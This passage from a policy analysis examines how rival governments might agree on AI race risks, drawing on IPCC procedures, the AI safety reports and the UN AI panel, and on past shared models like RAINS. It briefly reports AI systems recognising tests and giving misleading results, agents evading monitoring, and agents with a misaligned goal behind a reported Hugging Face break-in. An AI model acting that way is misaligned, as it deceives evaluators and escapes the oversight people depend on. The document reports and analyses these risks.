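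Even short answers can reveal secrets if there are enough of them. Seven yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from 128, so rivals should limit the number of questions in advance.

### Two systems and one question

Each rival could run its own system instead of trusting a single one. Suppose Country 1 and Country 2 agree to estimate how much higher the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2040 would be if they raced than if they kept to a baseline pace. They define a catastrophe and assemble a shared file of evidence. Either side can add documents, but neither can remove the other's.

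Next the two countries fix the method, including the instructions to the systems, the languages and the number of runs. They test both systems on the same questions with known answers, then freeze a copy of each. Each country then runs its assessment separately.

To exchange results at the same time, each country first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the report. They exchange the reports only after both codes have arrived, so neither can adjust its findings to suit the other's.

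A government could still run its system 50 times in secret and submit the most convenient answer. To make this harder, the two countries could freeze the models and then jointly draw the random numbers that the systems use. Each could also let the other's inspectors repeat a sample of the runs.

In this invented example, Country 1's system estimates a 12% risk of catastrophe from racing and 6% at the baseline pace. Country 2's system estimates 15% and 4%. If each country would lose 250 in a catastrophe, then c, the expected loss added by racing, is 15 using Country 1's estimates and 27.5 using Country 2's. The gain from pulling ahead is 16, so mutual restraint could be stable under Country 2's estimates but not under Country 1's.

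The countries then trace the disagreement. Country 1's system assumed that the baseline pace would allow one extra year of safety testing, and Country 2's assumed two. They run both systems again with each assumption:

| Extra testing time | Country 1's system: race, baseline | c | Country 2's system: race, baseline | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 12%, 6% | 15 | 15%, 8% | 17.5 |
| Two years | 12%, 3% | 22.5 | 15%, 4% | 27.5 |

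Most of the gap came from this assumption. Both systems' estimates of c are above 16 if the slower pace would provide two extra years, so officials should focus on how much time it would provide. Finally, the countries publish both sets of figures, the remaining disagreement and a statement of what each country accepts.

Letting another AI settle the dispute would be risky. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used AI models to judge other models' answers. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they made the same mistakes.

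### What agreement is worth

Suppose a government initially puts the chance of severe danger at 20%. Two systems each detect severe danger 80% of the time when it exists and give a false alarm 20% of the time when it does not. After one warning, the government should raise its estimate to 50%.

If the systems' errors are independent, both will warn 64% of the time when the danger is severe (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of the time when it is not (0.2 × 0.2). Two warnings should then raise the estimate to 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032), or 80%. But if the second system always gives the same answer as the first, its warning should leave the estimate at 50%.

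Real systems probably lie in between. In the table below, the second system copies the first in some cases and judges independently in the rest. As in an earlier example, c is 40 if the danger is severe and 10 if it is not.

| How often the second system copies the first | Chance of severe danger after two warnings | Average c | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 34 | 47% |
| 25% of cases | 68% | 30.4 | 53% |
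| 50% of cases | 60% | 28 | 57% |
| 75% of cases | 54% | 26.3 | 61% |
| Always | 50% | 25 | 64% |

If only one system gives a warning, the two answers cancel out and the estimate returns to 20%. The average c is then exactly 16, so a government would gain nothing by holding back, even if it were certain that its rival would.

Several studies suggest that the errors of models from different companies are strongly correlated. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs, so the overlap could grow as AI improves.

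Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older American models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But this measure can exaggerate dependence. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had copied the other.

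Adding more AI systems may not make an assessment much more reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. Rivals may therefore learn more by investigating dissenting answers than by counting votes. Confidence is not a reliable guide either. In a small sample, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers.

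Agreement between public models is weak evidence about AI risk itself. In Kauk's survey, the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Many models may therefore be repeating an average of what people have published. An American and a Chinese model that both answer 10% could be drawing on the same surveys.

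None of these results shows which row of the table is right for a risk assessment, but the top row looks too optimistic. Rivals could make their systems more independent by using different methods and by keeping published risk estimates out of the training data, as Kauk suggests for future tests. National bias could even make agreement more informative, because a warning from both systems is harder to dismiss if one tends to overestimate the danger and the other to underestimate it.

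### What cooperation gives away

Working together on an assessment could also help a rival build more powerful AI. Bucknall and colleagues worry that joint safety research could advance AI in general, help one side more than the other, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for sabotage. They think it is easier for rivals to cooperate on verification research and shared safety procedures than on joint testing or shared infrastructure.

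Testing is difficult because assessors try to discover the most a model can do, and a technique that draws out a hidden ability may also make the rival's models more useful. Asking models to "think step by step", for instance, improved their performance on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer measure its progress towards that ability. Designing a test for cyberattacks may require detailed knowledge of a country's own networks and their weaknesses.

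The two-system protocol limits these leaks because each country can keep its model and computers to itself. The shared file could contain published research and tests of less sensitive behaviour, such as whether models give false information. Countries could run cyber tests privately and report only the results, or give the details to a confidential intermediary.

However, secrecy can prevent mutual restraint. Suppose Country 2 has unpublished evidence that the baseline pace would allow two extra years of testing. If Country 2 keeps that evidence out of the file, Country 1 might believe that c is 15. Country 1 would then race whatever Country 2 did, even if the full evidence would have persuaded both countries that mutual restraint could hold.

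## How the climate panel and the AI panels reach accepted findings

Two rivals' AI systems could agree on a figure without either government accepting it. Climate science has the longest record of governments accepting findings together. Through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), nearly 200 governments have agreed, sentence by sentence, on what scientists know about global warming. Two newer bodies assess AI: the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit, and a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025. Both work much faster than the IPCC, but they publish without asking governments to approve their findings.

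### How governments approve a climate finding

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. The US government had pressed for a panel that answered to governments, because it did not want to leave the subject to independent scientists. The IPCC does no research of its own. It assesses published work in three large reports, on the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it, and then combines them in a synthesis report. Each of the three reports goes through the same steps:

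1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The panel's bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect, chooses among them.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it.
4. The authors revise it, and both experts and governments review the second draft.
5. The authors prepare a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments comment on that too.
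6. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They then accept the full report as a whole, without debating each line.

For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors dealt with 78,007 review comments, and the approval meeting lasted two weeks.

In the meeting, the chairs put a sentence from the summary on a screen and delegates propose changes. The scientists who wrote the full report can reject any change it does not support. If delegates disagree on a sentence, a smaller group rewords it and brings it back. The rules call for consensus, although a government that still disagrees can ask to have its view recorded. Governments therefore decide which claims appear in the summary, but they can choose only from claims the scientists accept.

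IPCC reports also use fixed terms for uncertainty, called calibrated language. A confidence level, from very low to very high, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. A likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. "Likely", for example, means at least 66%, so governments that approve the word are approving the same range.

An AI panel could use the same scale. Suppose it reported how likely severe danger was, and suppose, as in an earlier example, that c (the extra danger from racing) is 40 if the danger is severe and 10 if it is not. With the gain from pulling ahead still at 16, rivals could read each phrase as follows:

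| Phrase | Chance of severe danger | Average c | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 37–40 | 40–43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 30–40 | 40–54% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 20–30 | 54–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–20 | 80% or higher, or none |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 10–13 | None: racing is always better |

"Unlikely" would be the least helpful finding. Mutual restraint becomes possible once the chance of severe danger passes 20%, which is in the middle of the probability band that "unlikely" covers, so the rivals could not tell whether restraint was possible. An AI panel would do better to work out the probability at which the decision changes before choosing its bands.

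Readers can also misjudge probabilities that are given only in words. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers often took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean well under 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the phrase reduced the error. Adam Harris and colleagues found that Chinese and British readers interpreted the phrases differently, which would matter for an assessment that the US and Chinese governments both had to accept.

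### What approval has bought

In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over one adjective in a sentence about human responsibility for warming. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both large oil exporters, resisted the sentence, and the meeting settled on "a discernible human influence on global climate". Later summaries called it likely (2001), very likely (2007) and extremely likely (2013) that people had caused most of the recent warming. Governments, including those of oil exporters, took part in approving each of these findings, and in 2021 they agreed that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet.

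Once a government has approved a sentence in front of the others, it can't easily dismiss that sentence as a rival's propaganda, and negotiators can build on it instead of debating the science again. At the UN climate conference in Dubai in 2023, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030. They took the figure from an IPCC summary that they had already approved.

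A government can still distance itself from a report it has approved. In October 2018, the United States joined in approving a special report on 1.5°C of warming but declared that its acceptance did not imply endorsement of the findings. Two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to let a UN conference "welcome" the report. The four governments objected to that word but did not withdraw their approval of the report's sentences.

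Government approval of the climate panel's findings has done less to produce restraint. Global emissions kept rising after the 2023 Dubai climate summit, because a country can fully accept the science and still gain by leaving the cuts to others.

### What approval costs

The IPCC chose the writing team for its 2021 physical science report in early 2018, and the report could not cite papers that journals accepted after January 2021. The report took more than three years to produce and was six months out of date when it appeared. That delay is tolerable because the climate changes over decades.

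Governments' influence on the wording is harder to measure. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final summaries and found that government review and approval usually lengthened the summaries, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. In the summary whose changes the researchers traced, its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, mainly to improve clarity and rigour. Delegates at the meeting tended to ask for more examples and for points that mattered to their own policies. The summaries shrank only where the subject was politically sensitive and delegates failed to agree.

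One such failure concerned international cooperation, the part of climate policy closest to mutual restraint. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author, took part in the 2014 approval of that section in Berlin. He wrote afterwards that delegates would approve it only if the authors removed everything that made any government uncomfortable, and that this eliminated almost 75% of the text. At the same meeting, governments cut figures that sorted countries' emissions by income. The deleted material stayed in the full report, but without governments' line-by-line approval.

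Governments seem more willing to agree on how the world works than on who should act. The same could be true on an AI panel, where delegates might approve a sentence about how often AI agents evade monitoring but strike out one about how much the leading country would lose by waiting. Rivals would need both findings to judge whether restraint could hold.

A veto has a second effect, which is easier to miss. Suppose a body that needs every government's consent would issue a strong warning 40% of the time if the danger were severe and 1% of the time if it were not. Independent experts would warn 80% and 10% of the time respectively. A government that initially puts the chance of severe danger at 20% should then revise its estimate like this:

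| Assessor | After a strong warning | After no strong warning |
|---|---|---|
| Governments acting by consensus | 91% | 13% |
| Independent experts | 67% | 5% |

The veto makes a published warning more persuasive, because somebody with a reason to block it chose not to, but it also makes the absence of a warning less reassuring, because somebody may have blocked one. An official who reads a mild summary from such a body should therefore check the full report before concluding that the risk is low.

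### The panel without the United States

The US government has withdrawn its support for the IPCC. It told its scientists to skip a meeting of the panel in Hangzhou in February 2025, Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* reported. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on leaving both the IPCC and the UN's climate treaty, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*.

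About 18% of the panel's authors have come from the United States, more than twice the share of any other country. Benjamin Horton, who has contributed to past assessments, told The Japan Times (2025) that without the United States "the IPCC fails". The panel has continued so far, though with less money. The United States was absent from the next full meeting, in Bangkok in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) describes a budget shortfall, but also an opening for European countries and China to play bigger roles. American universities have formed an alliance to nominate authors, so American scientists can still help write the reports, but nobody can approve a summary on the US government's behalf.

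Robert Kopp, who has been a lead author for the panel, says in Rutgers' *President Trump Pulls U.S. Out of Global Climate Treaty* that the United States is no longer "signing onto a broadly accepted assessment". The withdrawal is a sobering precedent for AI, because decades of joint approval did not stop a government from leaving when its politics changed. But the government had to leave publicly, so every other country knows where it stands.

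The remaining members are struggling to schedule the panel's seventh assessment. More than two and a half years into the cycle, about 330 delegates from over 100 countries met in Bangkok and again failed to agree on when to publish the three main reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). Many governments want the reports in time for a 2028 review of climate pledges. Scientific American gave late 2029 as the date for the synthesis report. A smaller report on cities should come first, since the IPCC has scheduled its approval for March 2027.

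### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, became chair of the project. An interim version of the account appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because AI changes too quickly for yearly editions alone, the team also published two short updates in late 2025. The first covered new capabilities, and the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) reviewed technical safeguards and methods of managing risk.

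No government controls the text of the International AI Safety Report. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), its writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, who gave "technical feedback only". The writers used this feedback where they thought it appropriate, so an adviser could not force them to remove a sentence.

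China nominated an adviser for the second edition. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, were among the edition's senior advisers. The United States had backed the first edition but is not on the list of governments that nominated advisers for the second, and Bengio confirmed that it declined to support it. American scientists still took part, as writers from MIT, Stanford and Princeton and as senior advisers such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

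China's government supported the report and the US government did not, but American AI companies helped with it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the second edition, and no leading Chinese developer appears on the list of reviewers.

Supporting the AI report also commits a government to less than supporting an IPCC report does. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of the chair or any individual writer. A contributing government can therefore reject any finding without contradicting itself.

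The writers record disagreements among experts. For example, the first edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The summary is honest, but a government could accept all of it and still side with whichever group suited it.

The second edition also leaves open how fast AI will progress. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, for instance because data or energy run short. They also consider it plausible that progress will continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Their summary does not say how likely each path is. An IPCC author would have to assess those probabilities before calling one of the paths "likely", and a rival would need them to decide how fast to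 develop AI.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and Russia voted in favour, as did most American allies. The US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

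Two of the members are American and two are Chinese. Bengio is co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. All members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and finished its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report, published on 1 July, represents a "broad consensus" among the members, none of whom has to endorse every point, and it does not commit any government to anything. Ressa told reporters that the panel had been cautious and included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

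Even so, the members reported that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and that some AI systems can recognise tests and produce misleading results. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but it may arrive too late.

The panel produced its next publication even faster, releasing a September brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the incident became public. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. Researchers had long warned that these three conditions together could lead to loss of control. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control,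 but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable.

In the announcement, the panel says the problem is "not only a question of speed", because safeguards designed today may fail once AI agents can understand them and plan around them. So c could be large if a slowdown gave researchers time to design better safeguards, and small if the extra time would not help. The panel does not estimate which is more likely.

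The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. Much of what a country might gain by pulling ahead is military, so the panel can examine the danger but only part of the incentive to race.

Some critics doubt that the panel can be as neutral as it claims. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already political. He thinks the report treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable, and that this could deepen poorer countries' dependence on large technology companies. A government that wanted to dismiss the panel could make the same argument.

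A rival should also be careful about treating the two AI reports as independent evidence. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised the first and sit on the second, and the UN panel's report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its central claims. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as it would be for two AI models trained on the same surveys.

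### The three bodies compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Experts whom governments and observer organisations nominate | Independent experts under a chair | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writing team | The members, by broad consensus |
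| Access to company secrets | Little need for it, because the evidence is mostly public | No right of access, though AI companies review drafts | No right of access |
| Time between reports | About six to eight years for a full assessment | About a year, with short updates | About a year, with briefs as needed |
| Pace or restraint | Compares emissions paths but recommends none | Describes possible rates of AI progress but makes no policy recommendations | Warns that safeguards are falling behind but does not prescribe policy |
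| Use of AI in the work | Human authors wrote the last full assessment | Its account of the process describes only human writers and reviewers | Its account of the process describes only human members and staff |

As the last row shows, all three bodies offer precedents for getting people to accept an assessment, but not one produced largely by AI systems.

The climate panel is furthest ahead in the row on pace. In 2021, governments approved estimates of how much the world would warm on five emissions paths, from about 1.4°C by the end of the century on the lowest to about 4.4°C on the highest. A government can subtract the lowest estimate from the highest to see how much warming would be avoided if everybody showed restraint. These estimates are the climate equivalent of the table of speeds that AI rivals need. Physicists can calculate the effect of carbon dioxide from well-tested laws,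 but nobody has such laws for AI.

### What creates common knowledge between governments

Publication can make it common knowledge that a finding exists. The UN sent its panel's report to all 193 member states days before they discussed AI at a conference in Geneva, which Brookings describes as the first international AI forum to include them all. Ressa said that the world can no longer claim it did not know. The report also reached readers in China. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and a research centre at Fudan University, a leading university in Shanghai, gave its own account in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

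Each rival also needs to know whether the other accepts the finding. Suppose a government would hold back with 80% probability if it accepted a warning and 20% if it did not. If its rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the government has accepted the warning, the rival should estimate a 56% chance of restraint. This is below the 64% threshold that applies when c is 25, so the rival should race. If public approval raised the chance of acceptance to 95%, the chance of restraint would rise to 77%, which is above the threshold.

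At an IPCC approval session, delegates speaking for their governments approve the exact wording in front of one another, so each government can see what the others have accepted. The AI reports have no equivalent. An adviser to the International AI Safety Report comments on a draft that somebody else controls. A member of the UN panel has promised not to take instructions from any government, which makes the member's judgement more credible but means it can't be taken as a government's position. A Chinese scientist's agreement may show what well-informed people in China believe, but it is weak evidence about what the Chinese government will do.

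Reservations can undo the effect. When the United States said in 2018 that acceptance did not imply endorsement, other governments could no longer treat its approval as a sign of belief. In the example above, such a statement might lower the chance of acceptance from 95% back to 60%, and the rival would go back to racing. Governments taking part in an AI assessment would therefore need to agree in advance on what approval means. The wording "We accept this as a basis for our own decisions" would be demanding but useful.

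Public procedures can also make disagreement common knowledge. Every government learned from the 117 to 2 vote that the United States rejected the UN panel, which had not yet written anything. American officials do not necessarily reject the panel's findings and may well hold similar views in private, but the Chinese government cannot assume that they do. By early 2026, the United States had also moved to leave the IPCC and declined to support the second International AI Safety Report, while China had taken part in both and in the UN panel. None of these bodies can currently show that the two leading AI powers accept the same finding.

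### Whether AI should have its own IPCC

The best argument for copying the IPCC is its record of getting hostile governments to agree. Oil exporters and small islands at risk from rising seas have approved the same sentences. Governments did the same on a smaller scale for ozone and acid rain. Joint approval also means that each government has officials who have read the draft, argued over it and can defend it at home. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that international agreements on AI cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk. Existing AI bodies can inform such an assessment, but someone would still have to get governments to adopt it.

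Speed is the most obvious difficulty. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of some software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks AI can complete would become about 3 to 8 times as long in the year between the two editions of the International AI Safety Report, and 6 to 23 times as long during an 18-month government review. Delegates would be approving a description of AI systems that developers had already replaced. Chatham House doubts that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up.

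But the approval meeting takes only a week or two. Most of the delay at the IPCC comes from choosing authors, writing, reviewing and, at present, arguing about the timetable. AI systems could speed up the writing and help sort comments. Governments could also approve the slow-changing parts once, such as the definition of a catastrophe, the probability scale and the method, and then meet at short notice to approve new figures. The UN panel's two-month brief shows that experts can work this quickly. Whether governments can is less certain, since each delegation has to consult ministers at home and nobody has tried line-by-line approval at such a pace.

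Secrecy is a deeper problem, because line-by-line approval depends on evidence that everyone can see. When a delegate challenges an IPCC sentence, the authors can cite the chapter it came from and the published papers behind that chapter. For AI, the decisive evidence is often in a company's test results. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Chatham House adds that companies regard their training data, designs and safety tests as proprietary, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes.

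A panel could still do a good deal with public evidence. Panel members were able to write a brief on the Hugging Face break-in because the incident had become public. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems and the company had kept quiet, there might have been no brief. For evidence that must stay secret, rivals could use a confidential intermediary or run separate systems and exchange only the results. Delegates would then have to approve some sentences without seeing the evidence behind them, so they would need to trust the method. Discussing secrets among delegates from nearly 200 countries would also be risky, so a small group that included the United States and China could review the sensitive findings first and then submit a public version to the other countries.

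Chatham House also warns that consensus at the UN tends to produce wording so weak that nobody objects to it. A stronger sentence is less likely to survive when more governments can block it. If each government had a 1% chance of blocking a sentence, independently of the others, the sentence would survive 37% of the time with 100 governments and 95% of the time with five. A smaller group would help, though the governments that matter most for AI also have the most reason to object.

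The IPCC's history suggests that weak wording can become stronger over time. "Discernible" became "unequivocal" in 26 years, as the evidence grew and governments found it harder to resist. AI rivals may not have that long, but they could start with the risks they already agree on. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that major powers are converging on four dangers: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. The piece calls the last of these the most debated. Unfortunately, the case for slowing down together depends most on it.

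Governments could also approve a summary that records their disagreement. In the earlier example, the two countries' systems estimated c at 15 and 27.5, mostly because they assumed different amounts of testing time. A consensus summary might include only the statement that racing "may increase risks", and neither country could learn from that whether restraint could hold. A more useful summary would include both estimates and the assumption behind most of the difference. Each delegation would then be approving an accurate account of what the other believed, without giving up its own figure.

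## Models and technical findings that adversaries have shared

Governments on opposite sides of a negotiation have sometimes relied on the same computer model or technical finding without approving its wording line by line. Countries from both sides of the Iron Curtain used one model to divide up cuts in sulphur pollution. Rich and poor countries tested plans for mining the ocean floor with a model from an American university. Western and Soviet scientists agreed on how to detect nuclear tests, but new data led them to disagree within months. Scientists from four countries compared their models of the ozone layer shortly before governments agreed to protect it.

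### A shared model of acid rain

Sulphur from burning coal and oil can drift across several borders before it falls as acid rain. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did this without an integrated computer model. Requiring the same percentage cut from every country was simple to negotiate, but it did not account for where each country's sulphur landed or how much each would have to pay to remove it.

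RAINS, the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, took both into account. Scientists built and ran it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna that scientific bodies from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had founded in 1972. It worked in four steps:

1. It estimated each country's emissions from the fuel the country burned, the sulphur in that fuel and the share that filters removed.
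2. It used results from a European weather and pollution model to estimate where the sulphur would land.
3. It compared the sulphur landing in each area with the area's critical load, the most that soils and lakes can absorb without lasting harm.
4. It searched for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would meet a chosen environmental target.

Much of this was easy to check. For example, a million tonnes of coal containing 2% sulphur holds 20,000 tonnes of sulphur, and if filters remove 90% of it, at most 2,000 tonnes escape.

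The last step shows why a shared model was useful. Suppose two countries pollute the same forest and want to reduce the sulphur falling on it by 12 tonnes. Country 1 can cut emissions at a cost of 1 per tonne, and 60% of its sulphur lands on the forest. Country 2 pays 2 per tonne, and only 20% of its sulphur lands there. If both cut the same amount, each must cut 15 tonnes, at a total cost of 45. If Country 1 makes all the cuts, it must cut 20 tonnes, at a cost of 20. In an early paper on the model, Amann, Hettelingh and colleagues likewise found that a cooperative European programme would have a cost advantage.

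Under the cheaper plan, Country 1 pays 20 instead of 15, while Country 2 saves 30. Governments could use RAINS to find this plan, but they still had to decide whether it was fair and whether Country 2 should compensate Country 1.

Governments supplied much of the data. They reported their emissions and energy plans, and their scientists mapped their countries' critical loads using a common method. National experts could then check their country's entries and ask for corrections. A ministry that disliked a result would have found it awkward to blame figures it had submitted. Monitoring stations across Europe also measured sulphur deposition, which made false figures about current emissions harder to sustain. A ministry could still have exaggerated its future coal use to make cuts look expensive.

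Governments could also run the model without IIASA's help, since it worked on an ordinary personal computer. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* reports that governments, companies, universities and environmental groups in more than 50 countries received about 900 copies. Other research groups built similar models, and Schöpp, one of IIASA's modellers, writes that their results, like those from RAINS, pointed to the weakness of flat-rate cuts.

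Hordijk, who led the project from 1984 to 1987, credits its success to close cooperation between scientists and negotiators. The RAINS team spent years finding out which questions the negotiators needed to answer, whereas scientists often assume, he writes, that a convincing forecast of damage should be enough to make governments act. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* adds that IIASA encouraged scientists from East and West to work together.

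Governments signed the resulting Second Sulphur Protocol in Oslo in 1994. IIASA describes it as the first major environmental agreement with a computer model at the centre of the negotiations. Each country accepted a different target, and together the countries aimed to close at least 60% of the gap between sulphur deposition and critical loads.

Politics strained the arrangement. In 1982 the US government stopped supporting IIASA, and a private American academy took over the country's membership. In the final negotiations, several governments refused to make their modelled cuts by 2000 and bargained for more time. Britain, for instance, promised an 80% cut but took until 2010 to deliver it in full. European sulphur dioxide emissions have since fallen by 80% or more from their peak. The protocol doesn't account for the whole fall, because heavy industry also collapsed in Eastern Europe and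 many power stations switched from coal to gas.

RAINS has outlasted most such efforts. According to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, the successor model, GAINS, shaped the 2012 revision of a further agreement, and IIASA still prepares reports for the negotiators. RAINS is a less helpful precedent for rivals in an arms race, because by 1994 the Cold War was over and no country expected to dominate the others by emitting more sulphur.

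### An American model of seabed mining

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's territory. The rules for mining them became the most controversial part of the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, according to Calfee. Developing countries wanted an international authority to collect a generous share of the profits. Industrialised countries wanted terms that would not deter companies from mining. Nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so neither side knew how large the profits would be.

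In 1978 J. D. Nyhart and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a model of a mining project's costs and revenues. Users could enter proposed fees, royalties and profit shares, and the model would estimate the company's return and the authority's income. Americans had built and funded the model, and American companies hoped to be among the first miners, so delegates from developing countries had good reason to be wary.

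James Sebenius, who worked on the American delegation, studied this case and three others to find out how models help negotiators. In *The computer as mediator* (1982), he argues that a model can act as a mediator if it appears independent and credible. The MIT team represented no government and had built its model before the talks became stuck on fees. Quaker and Methodist groups arranged informal meetings where delegates could question the modellers away from the conference floor.

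The results also went against both sides' positions, and both delegations reconsidered. In *Getting to Yes*, their 1981 book on negotiation, Roger Fisher and William Ury recount that India had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per mining site, while the United States wanted no initial fee. The model suggested that India's fee would make mining almost impossible, because companies would have to pay it about five years before they earned anything. It also suggested that companies could afford some initial fee, contrary to what the companies had told American officials.

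A simple calculation shows how much the timing of the fee mattered. Suppose a mining company needs a 15% annual return, and the authority could earn 5% a year on its money. Paying $60 million now costs the company as much as paying $121 million in five years, but the authority would value that $60 million the same as $77 million in five years. Both would be better off if the company paid $100 million in five years, once production began. Two delegations arguing over whether $60 million was too much could easily miss this.

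Sebenius also points out that negotiators who change position because of a model can say the analysis convinced them, rather than admit conceding to an opponent. That might be useful to a government that had publicly dismissed the dangers of AI.

Under the final terms, a mining company would pay $500,000 with each application and $1 million a year until production began. It would then make larger payments based on output and, if it chose, profits. Governments adopted the whole Law of the Sea Convention on 30 April 1982, and it opened for signature that December (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne 2002, *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*).

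The United States, under President Reagan, voted against the Law of the Sea Convention, objecting to the powers of the new authority, limits on production and rules that would make companies share their technology. The MIT model could not settle any of these disputes, because the delegates disagreed about who should control the seabed as well as how much money it would yield. In 1994 a later agreement removed most of the financial terms that delegates had negotiated with the model's help. *Mineral Resources of Stateless Space* called the United States the most notable non-member in 2005, and the country still has not joined.

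The expected mining boom did not happen either. The International Seabed Authority later hired another MIT group, the Materials Systems Laboratory, whose *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) compares ways for companies to pay for mining rights. Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) report that negotiators are still working on the rules for commercial mining. A trusted model helped opponents agree on a price decades before anyone needed one, but it did not keep the most important potential miner in the agreement.

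### The experts who agreed too soon

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests. Each feared that the other would cheat by testing underground, where an explosion can look like an earthquake. President Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, therefore asked scientists whether a monitoring system could catch violations.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the West sent one team with members from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. According to the National Security Archive, the main methods the experts studied were sampling the air for radioactive debris and detecting sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals.

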